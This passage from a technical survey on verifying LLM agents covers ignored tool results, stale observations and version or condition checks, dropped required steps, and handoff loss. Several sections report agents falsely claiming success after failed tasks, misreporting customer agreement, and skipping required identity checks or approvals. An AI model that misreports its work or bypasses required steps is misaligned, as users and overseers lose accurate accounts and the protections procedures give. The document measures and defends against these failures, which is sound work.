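| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% |

Apart from the two Llama models, no model ignored the tool's result in more than 5.5% of cases. Every model except Llama-3.1-8B skipped the tool more often than it ignored the result. The Result-Ignore rates are shares of all runs, including those in which the model never called the tool. Among runs with a call, GPT-5.4 Mini ignored the result in about 6% and Llama-3.1-8B in about 38%. Llama-3.1-8B also called a tool for 98.4% of the questions that needed none, so a model that calls tools readily may still not use what they return.

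These rates may not carry over to other agents. The contradictory values make a model more likely to ignore the tool, while the finance prompt, which Soni prints as representative, makes this less likely by describing the tool's result as "ground truth". The subject may matter too. The median model (excluding the two Llamas) ignored 12.2% of results in finance but only 0.7% in cybersecurity, judged by the fixed rule alone. However, that rule can count a faithful paraphrase as a failure, and the three sets of labels agreed least in finance (κ = 0.51).

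Each question also involved a single round of tool use with a short result, so the test provides little evidence about agents that misread long results or lose track of earlier ones. *ToolMATH* (2026), a benchmark with longer sequences of calls, has one category for reasoning that contradicts a result and another for reasoning that continues for several steps without using a result.

A program can check for an ignored result by searching the agent's answer for the value the tool returned. A language model can do the same comparison and allow for rounding or different wording. Neither method reliably catches a correct number that the agent has misinterpreted. In the lamp exchange, an agent that mistook the price of one lamp for the price of two could still mention $48 and pass the search. If the agent had to write out the extra charge as 2 × 48 − 40 = 56, a program could compare 56 with the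 customer's limit. A field named `unit_price` would also make the misreading less likely.

Prompts that prevent one of these faults can encourage the other. Soni's finance prompt requires the model to report the tool's value even if it seems wrong, which helps keep an old stock price out of the answer. An agent that followed the same rule in the people search would report all 160,884 people. A general warning to distrust tools doesn't solve this either. In Dip and colleagues' experiment, 73.3% of answers were still wrong with such a warning. A developer can avoid the conflict by having the harness test each result first and telling the agent to rely on those that pass.

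## Checking that what the agent read is still true

An agent can read a record correctly and still act wrongly because the record has since changed. In the lamp exchange, the agent read a price of $42 and acted the next day, when the price was $48. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, call an observation stale if it is still in the agent's context (the text that the model receives at each step) but no longer matches what a new read of the same source would return. In their example, an agent reads that a shop ships orders of 100 or more for free. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 in the shop's settings file, and the agent tells a customer that an order of 60 doesn't qualify.

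### Why the gap is long

Ordinary programs can also act on outdated data, but they often read and write within milliseconds. A database can also lock a record, or work from a fixed copy, until an operation finishes. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) contrasts this with an agent that reads a value and then generates text while another agent overwrites the value. Locking the record while the agent generates text would hold up everyone else who needs it. As *CoAgent* (2026) explains, the value stays in the agent's context as a fixed premise until the agent rereads the source or receives a message about the change.

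In a long plan, an agent may use a fact many steps after reading it. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts a single reasoning step at 5 to 15 seconds for agents that operate a web browser. At 10 seconds each, 40 steps take nearly seven minutes, and waiting for human approval can add hours.

Meanwhile, customers, staff, scheduled jobs and other agents keep changing the same records. These ordinary changes are enough to cause the error, though someone could also change a record on purpose to mislead an agent.

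### The chance of a change

Suppose a record changes at an average rate *λ*, and the gap between reading and acting is *t*. If changes arrive independently and at a constant rate, the chance of no change in the gap is e^(−*λt*). The chance of at least one is therefore

*P* = 1 − e^(−*λt*).

For a record that changes twice an hour, the formula gives these results.

| Gap | *λt* | Chance of at least one change |
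|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.0056 | 0.6% |
| 90 seconds | 0.05 | 5% |
| 15 minutes | 0.5 | 39% |
| 8 hours | 16 | nearly 100% |

If the agent relies on several records that change independently, their rates of change add. With five such records, the chance that at least one changes during a 90-second gap rises from 5% to 22%. But many changes don't matter to the action. If only one change in ten does, the relevant rate is *λ*/10, and the chance of a relevant change to one record over 15 minutes falls from 39% to 5%.

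Real changes often come in clusters, such as when a sale changes hundreds of prices at once. They can also coincide with the agent's own work. A customer who asks the agent for a refund may also phone the shop, leading an employee to edit the same order while the agent is planning. In that case, a rate of change averaged over the whole day would understate the risk.

### Telling the agent about a change

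A program can watch the sources and warn the agent when one changes. Liu and colleagues tested this on 40 questions from HotpotQA, with the source texts stored as files. They altered facts in the files, let the agent read the altered version, then restored the original text. The table shows how many of the 40 questions each model answered correctly according to the restored files.

| What happened after the agent read the file | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
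|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the files never changed | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| The file changed without notice | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| The agent received a notice of the change | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| The agent had to view the change before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| A program corrected or removed the old text | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Some correct answers in the second row may have come from the models' training, because HotpotQA asks about real facts. A notice helped mainly when it led the agent to reread the file. GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread the file, but in only 6 of the other 22.

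The program in the bottom row is the researchers' own system, Concord, which links each piece of text in the context to its source. The prototype detects only edits made through one tool, and it doesn't revise summaries or plans that the agent has already written from the old text. An up-to-date context can also become stale while the model writes its next call, so the write needs its own check.

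### Three checks before a write

Suppose the agent has read the $42 price and is ready to exchange the lamp. There are three common ways to check that the exchange is still right.

- **Re-reading.** The agent or the surrounding program fetches the price again, compares it with the limit, and then sends the call. If the model makes the comparison, it needs another reasoning step, which opens a new gap of several seconds. Ordinary code is much faster, but the price can still change between the second read and the write.
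- **Version check.** Each record has a version number that increases with every change. The program stores the number when the agent reads the record, and the write takes effect only if the number is still the same. The database compares and writes in one indivisible operation, so nothing can change in between.
- **Condition check.** The write takes effect only if the facts that justified it still hold, which here means that the extra charge is under $50. This is also one indivisible operation.

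If the price had risen to $44 per lamp, the extra charge would be 2 × 44 − 40 = $48. A version check would stop the exchange, while a condition check would correctly allow it. At a price of $48 per lamp, both checks would stop it. The shop's `exchange_item` tool can't support the condition check because it has no field for the limit. If a `max_extra_charge` field were added, the shop's server could compare the limit with the current price as part of the exchange.

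Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, illustrate the difference with a snapshot, a saved copy of a dataset. An agent has read that the snapshot passed validation and wants to promote it. The record is at version 17. In simplified SQL, the two checks look like this:

```sql
-- Version check
UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = TRUE, version = version + 1
WHERE id = 'S1' AND version = 17;

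-- Condition check
UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = TRUE, version = version + 1
WHERE id = 'S1' AND validation = 'PASSED' AND promoted = FALSE
  AND policy = 'ALLOWED' AND integrity = 'OK';
```

If no record meets the conditions after `WHERE`, the database changes nothing and reports that it updated zero rows.

| Change before the write | New version | Version check | Condition check |
|---|---|---|---|
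| The snapshot fails a new validation | 18 | blocks | blocks |
| An audit updates the record | 18 | blocks | allows |
| A monitoring note goes into another table | 17 | allows | allows |

The failed validation and the audit update both advance the version, but only the failed validation makes the promotion unsafe.

### What each check let through

Zheng and colleagues built 16 operations of this kind on the PostgreSQL database, including restarting a failed job, deleting a file and granting someone a role. In the main comparison, a script proposed the correct action for the state the agent had seen, and another process then changed the data at the worst possible moment. They tested each check on 1,600 harmful changes, 1,600 harmless ones and 320 runs without a change.

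| Check | Unsafe writes after 1,600 harmful changes | Writes blocked after 1,600 harmless changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,600 | 0 |
| Re-reading | 1,600 | 0 |
| Version of the record | 0 | 1,280 |
| Version of the whole database | 0 | 1,600 |
| Conditions | 0 | 0 |

The version check blocked 80% of the harmless cases because the researchers designed 80% of the harmless changes to advance the record's version. In a real system, the share blocked would depend on how often people edit fields that don't matter to the action.

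Re-reading did no better than no check because every change landed between the second read and the write. Both approaches were unsafe in 45.5% of all 3,520 runs. In separate timed tests, up to 16 processes made changes at random moments. Re-reading then led to unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, while unchecked writes were unsafe in 66.0% of attempts in one of the busiest settings. Re-reading in code therefore removes most of the risk when changes arrive by chance. If a record changes twice an hour, the chance of a change landing in a 0.1-second gap between the second read and the write is about 1 in 18,000.

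The timed tests also show how the simple arrival model can fail. With 16 processes, lengthening the gap from 0.05 to 0.3 seconds raised the share of attempts hit by a change from under 10% to about 70% or more in the settings where at least 30% of changes were harmless. That is more than the sixfold increase the formula allows for a gap six times as long. The likely reason is that the processes targeted recently created records, so the rate of changes to any one record wasn't constant.

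A version check also depends on where the version number comes from. Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,456 proposals from three small language models, each of which included the version number the model expected. When the check used the model's number, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write. In 43.7% of its proposals, one model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had been shown. If a harmful change happened to advance the record to that number, the check passed. There were no unsafe writes when the program used the number it had stored at the time of the read.

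### Conditions that nobody wrote down

A condition check protects only against the changes that its author thought of. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that the listed conditions didn't cover, such as an approval that had expired or a newer snapshot that someone had already promoted. The condition check let all five through. The version check stopped the three that changed the record itself but missed the two that changed other tables.

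A developer who isn't sure they have listed every condition may therefore prefer a version check for actions that are hard to undo, and accept some unnecessary stops. The program can also combine the two checks: if the version has changed, it tests the known conditions and sends the remaining cases to a person.

Adding a missing condition may not prevent an error if the check reads outdated data. In one of the missed hazards, a file was deleted just after another job had started to refer to it. The researchers changed the delete command to check for such references. The check worked if the reference was already saved, but failed in all 100 trials where the two operations overlapped, because it read the data as it stood before the reference was saved. Making both operations lock the file's record first prevented all 100 unsafe deletions.

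After a block, the agent has to decide what to do next. In another test, every block was justified and no retry would have been safe. Four small models still retried in 48.2% of cases when the message contained only a notice that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the record. The rate was 26.6% when the copy was current, and 1.6% when the message also included the failed condition and the current value. A condition check would block the retry too, but a version check might let it through, because the program may have stored the new version when the agent reread the record.

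### How long the gap is in practice

When data changes after an agent reads it but before the agent acts on it, security researchers call the problem "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built TOCTOU-Bench from 66 banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, each requiring at least two tool calls. They judged by hand whether a later call relied on something an earlier call had read, and found that it did in 56 of the tasks. A change between those calls could matter, but the count doesn't measure how often such changes occur.

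They tried three remedies with GPT-4o, an older model:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage such plans reduced the number of exposed plans only from 55 to 53.
- An automatic detector, which judged pairs of tools by their descriptions, found 25% of the exposed reference sequences and 14% of the exposed plans that the agent actually made.
- Fusing two tools into one call cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. This works only if the model doesn't need to interpret the first result before the second action.

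Together, the three reduced the share of executed runs with an exposed sequence from 12% to 8%. The 12% is hard to reconcile with 55 exposed plans out of 66, unless it includes only the cases the detector found.

Jiang and colleagues tested ten browser agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites. In one case, the user wants a plane ticket for $600 or less, and the price rises from $500 to $700 while the agent is planning. In another, a late advertisement pushes an item down the page, so a click meant for the item lands on the ad. (This is a stale observation, not a wrong referent, because the agent chose the right item when it looked.)

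All ten agents failed every case in which a value changed or a time limit expired. Three avoided errors when items moved, because they selected page elements by identity instead of clicking at a screen position. Some cases were nearly impossible to pass. In two of them, the agent had to report the current price of a stock or Bitcoin from a page that updated every few seconds, so an agent that took ten seconds to answer would usually report an old price.

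The researchers then added a check to one agent. The check records changes to the page's structure, text and layout while the model plans, and if it finds any, it cancels the action and alerts the user. The agent had gone wrong in all 14 cases before, but with the check it went wrong in none of them over ten runs each. A prompt that warned the agent about page changes made no measurable difference.

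The check reduced the gap from about 10 seconds to 0.13. For a page that changes every five seconds on average, the arrival formula gives an 86% chance of a change during the longer gap and 2.6% during the shorter one. Some gap remains because browsers can't check a page and click on it in one indivisible operation. The check also cancels actions after harmless changes, such as a refreshed advertisement. The test counted a canceled action as a success, so the result doesn't show that the agent could still finish its tasks.

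### Approvals that expire

When an action waits for approval, the facts the approver sees may be out of date by the time the action runs. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an £80 refund for a defective item, proposed when the agent's refund limit was £100.

| Change while the refund waits | Is the refund still justified? | Response |
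|---|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | yes | update the name |
| The limit falls to £90 | yes | keep the refund |
| The limit falls to £50 | no | block it |
| A correction shows that the item isn't defective | no | plan again |
| Another worker issues the refund | no | block it |

Each of the five changes advances a record's version, but only the last three invalidate the refund. The limit may also be stored outside the order record. Lyu and colleagues ran one such sequence 100 times. After the policy changed, checking only the order's version let the action through every time. Checking the policy's version in the same operation stopped all 100. The runs were identical, so they show that the flaw exists but not how common it is.

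A program can confirm that an approval is still valid and still act on outdated data. In a test run described in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026), one session read a file and queued a change for approval. Another session then saved a newer version. When the approval came through, the program rechecked the permission and the file path but not the file's version, and it overwrote the newer work. *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out that a log entry such as "Alice approved" doesn't identify what Alice reviewed. It proposes storing the evidence and policy version with the approval, and comparing that record with the pending action just before the action runs.

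An approval can also be correct for only a limited time. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) studied this in *Approved Too Late*, using five simulators of systems that adjust themselves, including a sensor network and a service that assigns jobs to servers. They applied a fixed rule to decide whether each proposed action was acceptable at that moment, then applied it again several simulator steps later. After eight steps, the verdict had changed in 5.3% to 48.4% of cases, depending on the simulator, including cases where an action had become acceptable. Among approvals that were correct when given, 3.4% to 24.7% had become wrong.

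The researchers' time limit depends on how close the system is to breaking the rule and how fast it has been moving:

steps allowed ≈ distance to the limit ÷ recent average change per step.

Suppose the sensor network is allowed to lose at most 10% of its messages. If it is losing 4%, and that rate has recently changed by about 1 percentage point per step, an approval expires after six steps. With approvals limited this way, 0% to 1.8% of those that got through had become wrong after eight steps. If the loss rate changes abruptly, it can still exceed 10% before the approval expires.

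A time limit can also achieve a low error rate by rejecting almost everything. Shraga and colleagues checked for this only in the sensor network, where their limit left performance unchanged and a fixed deadline made it worse. The fixed rule gave the approvals in that experiment. When four language models gave the approvals in the sensor network instead, 11.5% to 36.8% were wrong eight steps later. Shraga and colleagues did not test how accurate the models were when they gave the approvals, so some may have been wrong from the start.

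### From test results to a rate in use

Simulated environments can't show how often stale observations cause errors in real use, because their designers choose when the data changes. The failure rates that Liu, Zheng and Jiang and their colleagues report are mostly for cases where the data has already changed between the agent's reading it and acting on it. Shraga and colleagues let the simulators change on their own, but a step has no fixed length. Eight steps could last two seconds or eight minutes, depending on whether the system acts every quarter of a second or every minute.

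To measure how often records change before an agent acts on them, developers can log each record's version in their own pipeline when the agent reads it and again when the agent acts, then calculate the share of actions where the versions differ. Reviewing a sample of those actions shows how often the change mattered. The log should cover every record behind the decision, including policies and limits. For an older run without such a log, the trace contains only the value the agent read, so an engineer has to compare it with the source's change history at the time of the call.

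## Checking that no required step was dropped

An agent can skip a required step even if every call it makes is correct. Suppose a shop's policy requires the customer's agreement before a refund, and the agent issues the refund without asking. The call has the right order and the right amount, so checks on its contents pass. Local checks can't detect the missing question because they run on outputs, and a skipped step has no output. The schema doesn't help either, because it defines the fields in each call without specifying which calls a run must include.

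Even someone who reads the whole trace needs a list of the steps the agent should have taken, because the trace records only what it did. *ContractEval* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines an omission as a required step that applies to the request but has no matching evidence in the response or trace. If a policy requires a manager's approval only for refunds over $100, a missing approval for a $62.50 refund is not an omission.

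The researchers tested how well language models find faults without such a list. From 200 correct runs of ten written procedures, they made six faulty versions of each run, each with one fault, such as an omitted step or two steps in the wrong order. Models that saw only the response had an average detection score of 49.5%, and models that saw the trace scored 57.0%. The best model that saw the trace missed 29.0% of the faulty runs. A matching program found every fault when it had checked lists of both the required steps and the steps taken. The design nearly guaranteed that result, because the researchers had put the faults into the second list themselves. In practice, most of the difficulty is in producing the two lists.

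### How a run with a dropped step can end

The end state is what the records contain after the run. A dropped step may or may not change it.

| End state | What the agent tells the customer | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "I've refunded your order" | false success |
| Wrong | "I couldn't refund your order" | honest failure |
| Right, but the agent broke a required procedure | "I've refunded your order" | corrupt success |

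If the agent says it issued a refund but never called the refund tool, the order record will show no refund. If it refunds the right amount without asking, the record looks the same as after a proper run, so the error is visible only in the trace.

False successes and corrupt successes can both occur without a dropped step. An agent that refunds the wrong order and reports success has produced a false success, and an agent that misquotes the refund policy can produce a corrupt success.

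### Matching the policy to the trace

An engineer can look for omissions in four stages:

1. List the steps that the policy requires for this request, in order.
2. Match each step to evidence in the trace.
3. Compare the end state with the one that the request and policy call for.
4. Compare what the agent told the user with both the trace and the end state.

Here is an invented refund policy: "Verify the customer's identity before opening an order. Refund only orders delivered in the last 30 days. Get a manager's approval for refunds over $100. Before refunding, state the amount and payment method and wait for the customer to agree. Afterwards, reopen the order to confirm the refund."

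A customer asks for a refund on a damaged lamp, and the trace continues as follows.

1. `verify_identity` returns a match.
2. `get_order` returns order 40718823, which cost $62.50, paid by card, and arrived 12 days ago.
3. `refund_order` returns a success message.
4. `get_order` shows a refund of $62.50 to the card.
5. The agent writes, "As you agreed, I've refunded $62.50 to your card."

| Required step | Evidence | Result |
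|---|---|---|
| Verify identity before opening the order | line 1 comes before line 2 | done |
| Confirm delivery in the last 30 days | line 2 gives the date | condition met |
| Get a manager's approval over $100 | none | doesn't apply |
| Get the customer's agreement before refunding | none | missing |
| Issue the refund | line 3 | done |
| Open the order again | line 4 | done |

The end state is right but the agent skipped a required step, so this is a corrupt success. The agent's message is accurate about the amount and the card but false about the agreement. Comparing the message only with the order record would miss the false claim. The omission could also have caused harm, because a customer who wanted a replacement lamp would have had no chance to say so.

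The engineer should also check that the agent received the rule requiring the step. If an earlier agent's summary left the rule out, the error counts as loss at a handoff.

The third stage has to test every effect that the action should have had. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) defines success as a condition on the end state that is true only if all the expected effects are present and correct. For this refund, the condition is

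refund exists ∧ order = 40718823 ∧ amount = 62.50 ∧ method = card,

where ∧ means "and". A check that only looked for a refund record would also pass a refund of 62 cents. The full condition can give a false alarm if the record takes a few seconds to appear.

### Enforcing steps during the run

A program can apply some of these rules before the damage occurs. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) write rules about traces in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order in time. The rule about reopening the order would be

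G(refund → F reopen),

where G means "at every point in the run" and F means "at this point or later". Whenever the agent issues a refund, it must eventually open the order again.

The program can't report that this rule was broken until the run ends, because the agent might still comply. It can enforce the rule about agreement during the run. If the agent tries to issue a refund and the trace contains no agreement, the call would break the rule, so the program can block it.

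Elkoussy and Perez tested this kind of enforcement with seven models on artificial procedures of 2 to 50 required calls. In one version, the program blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the agent, but allowed the call if the agent repeated it. Compliance improved for five models and fell slightly for two. In a stricter version, the program ended the run after repeated violations. That was the worst setting for four of the seven models, because a stopped agent can't go back and do the missing step. A developer who wants a guarantee could keep blocking the refund without ending the run, so that the agent can still ask.

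### Corrupt success on τ-bench

The score in *τ*-bench, the customer service test, depends mainly on whether the database ends in the right state. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined how agents reached that state. They ran three models on airline and retail tasks, four times per task. GPT-5 then graded each run pass or fail in six categories, using the policy, the task's reference answer and the full transcript.

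| Category | What the judge checked | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | whether actions followed the rules | changing a destination when the policy forbids it |
| Policy faithfulness | whether statements about the rules were true | inventing a 48-hour free cancellation window |
| Execution consistency | whether claims matched the calls | never making a transfer that the customer had accepted |
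| Data faithfulness | whether the agent reported data accurately | quoting $282 when the tool results implied $542 |
| Intent adherence | whether the agent respected the customer's wishes | offering a transfer after the customer had refused one |
| Question fulfillment | whether the agent answered direct questions | transferring the customer without answering |

Let *U* be 1 if *τ*-bench counts the run as a success and 0 otherwise, and let *I*₁ to *I*₆ be 1 for each category passed. The stricter score is

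*U*′ = *U* × *I*₁ × *I*₂ × … × *I*₆,

so one failure in any category turns a success into a 0. The last column below is the share of reported successes that became 0.

| Model and domain | Reported success | Success without a violation | Corrupt share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
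| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The range of 27% to 78% includes more than dropped steps. Many of the violations are false statements, and the policy compliance category combines missing checks with forbidden actions. The category closest to a dropped step is execution consistency, which was violated in 22 of the 131 corrupt successes in the airline runs.

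Even some of those 22 were not the agent's fault. In one, a customer wanted to cancel a ticket, which the policy didn't allow. The agent refused and offered a new booking, which the customer accepted. But the simulated customer's message also contained the marker that ends the conversation, so the agent never got a turn to make the booking. *τ*-bench gave it full marks because the reference answer included no change to the database. If the agent had made the booking, it would have scored zero.

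An engineer has to check what the customer agreed to as well as whether they agreed. In another run, a customer agreed to a cheaper flight, with the refund going to a travel certificate. The airline's tool rejected the certificate, and the agent put the $2,580 refund on a gift card without asking again. The run counted as a success because the reference answer happened to specify the gift card. A program that only looked for a "yes" before the change would also have passed it.

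The researchers checked the judge's labels in all 131 airline cases and confirmed 93.8% to 95.2% of them, depending on the model. In a separate random sample of 150 of the judge's assessments, they confirmed 89.3%. If about 6% of GPT-5's airline cases were false alarms, its corrupt share would fall from 27% to about 25%. But these reviews covered violations that the judge had reported, so they don't show how many it missed. The score also gives an unanswered question the same weight as a forbidden cancellation.

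### Rules taken from the agent's instructions

Writing the list of required steps by hand takes time, so Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) automated it in *Willful Disobedience*. Their tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract rules from the agent's instructions and tool descriptions, then to check each trace against them. They applied it to 424 traces from *τ*²-bench, the successor to *τ*-bench. Checking a trace cost about two cents and took 139 seconds on average.

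Of 58 traces in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation. Across all 140 of that model's traces, AgentPex found 723 violations, including these:

| Violation | Instances |
|---|---|
| Sending text to the customer in the same message as a tool call | 449 |
| Not checking the records again after a change | 30 |
| Doing arithmetic without the required calculator tool | 11 |

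The first kind breaks a rule about message format, and it appeared in 128 of the 140 traces. It could account for nearly all of the 83%, so that figure is a poor measure of dropped steps. The second and third kinds are omissions, but together they make up less than 6% of the violations. In one skipped calculation, the agent correctly wrote "$248 + $259 = $507".

Some of the skipped checks may not have been required. AgentPex also has a model predict the calls that a request needs. In one trace, the agent correctly canceled two duplicate flights, but AgentPex marked it down for not opening the reservations again, a step that came from the predicted plan. Checking again is sensible, but an engineer should separate steps that the policy requires from steps that appear only in a model's predicted plan.

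More seriously, OpenAI's o4-mini changed customers' accounts without the required identity check in seven instances, which the other two models never did. None of the three models is current (Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024), so these counts don't describe today's agents.

The extracted list can also be incomplete, and a program can't report a skipped step that isn't on it. Sharma and colleagues compared ten passages of the instructions with the extracted rules and found that the rules covered nine; the tenth was about formatting. In another sample of ten rules, nine were accurate and one had lost a condition. A lost condition can make the program report a skipped step that wasn't required. If the refund policy's rule became "get a manager's approval" for every refund, for example, the program would report missing approvals for refunds that didn't need them.

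### Agents that report success after failing

False success is easier to define than corrupt success, because its definition uses only the end state and the agent's last message. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) collected 9,876 *τ*²-bench runs by eight models, of which 1,730 had failed. Advani used text patterns to sort the failures by their closing message. Messages with phrases such as "successfully" counted as claims of success, those with phrases such as "I'm unable to" counted as honest failures, and those with both or neither counted as ambiguous.

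| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

A human reviewer agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 200 that excluded ambiguous messages. The false success rates are shares of failed runs. As a share of all runs, false success is 6.2% overall and about 10% in airline and retail. The rate among failed runs also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

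In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also inspect and change the phone. This may explain the low rate, since an agent can't easily falsely claim a repair that the customer can test. But Advani had only one domain of this kind, with 15 false successes, so other differences between the domains could be responsible.

The label doesn't show which mistake caused the failure, but a second data set gives a better hint of dropped steps. In AppWorld, agents work with simulated apps for email, payments and shopping, and record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. Of 1,879 failed runs with such a record, 75.8% were marked "success". Runs with many read-only calls were especially likely to be false successes. That pattern fits an agent that looks up a payment and never sends it, but reports that it did. The sample included only agent designs that sometimes report failure, and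 the models, such as GPT-4o, are old.

More recent evidence comes from tests in which agents control robots. In *RUIBench* (2026), 82.1% of Claude Code's failed attempts and 70.9% of Codex's ended with a claim of completion. The agents made most of these claims without looking at the scene again. A separate model recognized 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's from images the agents had already received. *CodeActionBench* (2026) found lower rates, with false claims in 15.0% of failed attempts by GPT-6 Astra and in 26.8% and 34.2% for two set-ups of Claude Opus. These rates are lower partly because some attempts in *CodeActionBench* ended before the agent could make any claim.

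### Detecting false success from the text

Advani also compared two ways of finding false successes without access to the database. The first used a language model to judge from the run whether the agent had completed the task. The second used a simple detector trained on labeled runs to recognize words and word pairs that tend to appear in false successes.

The detector's AUROC (its chance of rating a false success as more suspicious than a true one) was about 83% on tasks that were not in its training data. None of the five judge models exceeded 64%, even though some received the full task specification. The judges tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence that the task was complete.

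Advani reports an even larger gap when each method flagged 10% of runs for human review: the detector found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. The published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the detector's test runs and about 45% of the judge's, so the two results aren't directly comparable. If 45% of runs are false successes, flagging 10% of runs can find at most 22% of them. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of false successes, so it gives a fairer comparison, and the detector still does better on it.

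Half of the runs the detector flagged at that setting were false alarms. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, AUROC fell to between 66% and 70%. With 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain, the best version's AUROC rose to between 79% and 83%. The detector can help a reviewer decide which runs to open first, but comparing the claim with the database shows directly whether the claim is true.

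### Progress reports during a task

Many agent programs stop when the model outputs a completion message, so a false message can make the program skip a required step. In one *τ*²-bench telecom run, the task required an internet speed of at least 200 megabits per second. The agent measured 27.5 but marked the task complete, and the program stopped.

In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) asked agents to end every message to the customer with a tag for the current stage: gathering information, ready to act, changed something but not finished, or finished. They worked out the correct stage by replaying the conversation and reading the simulated phone's state. The table shows how often four models reported the stage correctly on telecom tasks.

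| Model | Before acting | Partway through | After finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 91–99% | 6–12% | 87–89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

The figures for Sol and Astra exclude the effect of a formatting fault. Both put tags inside a JSON wrapper that the original parser rejected, and with that parser all of Astra's reports counted as wrong.

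Most of the wrong reports would not have stopped a run early. For the five models that did worst partway through the task, 82% to 90% of the well-formed wrong reports from that point gave an earlier stage, and the other 10% to 18% gave the task as finished. The wrong reports that Astra produced after finishing all gave an earlier stage. A program that relied on those reports might keep the agent working too long, but it wouldn't drop a required step.

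The risk grows when the remaining work is assigned to another system. In a separate test with scripted tasks, Wang and colleagues removed the tool for an unfinished step and assigned that step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. They made both changes together, so the result doesn't show which one mattered more.

Wang and colleagues advise developers to check progress reports against the task's actual state wherever they can. *Goal-Autopilot* (2026) goes further by letting only executable checks, not the model, determine that a task is done. The paper proves that no run then ends in a false success if the checks never pass wrongly and the plan includes every condition for success. A check that is too strict can only make the agent stop and report that it hasn't finished. But if the plan for the lamp refund tested only the order record,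 the run would pass without the customer's agreement.

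## Checking what was lost between cooperating agents

Even a complete plan can lose a required step when one agent hands the work to another. The receiving agent usually works from a written message and may not have access to what the first agent read. Suppose a shop requires a manager's approval for refunds over $100, and a customer asks for $180 back. One agent reads the policy and writes to a planning agent, which writes to a billing agent, which writes to a payment agent. Their messages use the same schema, with four required fields: an eight-digit order number, an amount, a next step from a permitted list, and a note of up to 200 characters.

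```json
{"order_number": "40718824", "amount": 180, "next_step": "ask_manager",
 "note": "Do not refund until a manager approves. No approval yet. If refused, offer a repair."}

{"order_number": "40718824", "amount": 180, "next_step": "refund",
 "note": "Customer needs this today. Manager approval is still to come."}

{"order_number": "40718824", "amount": 180, "next_step": "refund",
 "note": "Customer has been waiting and needs this today."}
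```

All three messages pass the schema check. The first contains the full rule, the second implies that approval can come later, and the third doesn't mention approval. The payment agent then sends the $180, as instructed.

Omission and weakening are two of five things that can happen to a constraint at a handoff.

| What happens | What the next agent receives |
|---|---|
| Omitted | "Refund $180 to the card" |
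| Weakened | "A manager normally approves these" |
| Stripped of its source or condition | "A manager approved this customer's refund," when the approval was for another order |
| Merged with another | "No approval needed under $200," which mixes a $100 limit for refunds with a $200 limit for store credit |
| Received and ignored | the full rule, but the agent refunds anyway |

Under the sorting procedure, the last row is a dropped step, because the instruction arrived intact.

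A single agent can also hand work to itself. When its context is nearly full, the surrounding program has the model write a summary, then restarts the model with that summary in place of the history. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), most popular agents use this process, called context compaction. OpenAI's coding agent Codex warns users that repeated compactions can make the model less accurate. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces Codex's compaction prompt, which instructs the model to write "a handoff summary for another LLM".

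Summaries tend to lose exact values, edge cases and exceptions to general rules first, according to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026). *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, six times more often than descriptions of what to build. An agent can reread its files to recover its progress, but not to recover an instruction that the user gave only in the conversation.

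### How a requirement loses its force

Sun and colleagues studied weakened constraints in 1,296 runs of invented office tasks, such as exporting customer data or changing an audit log. Each task had a blocker, a condition that forbids an action until someone resolves it. A reviewing model with the full record identified the blocker, a second call wrote the handoff, and a third call, the executor, chose an action based on the handoff without seeing the full policy. The reviewer found the blocker in every run, so none of the later failures came from missing it at the start.

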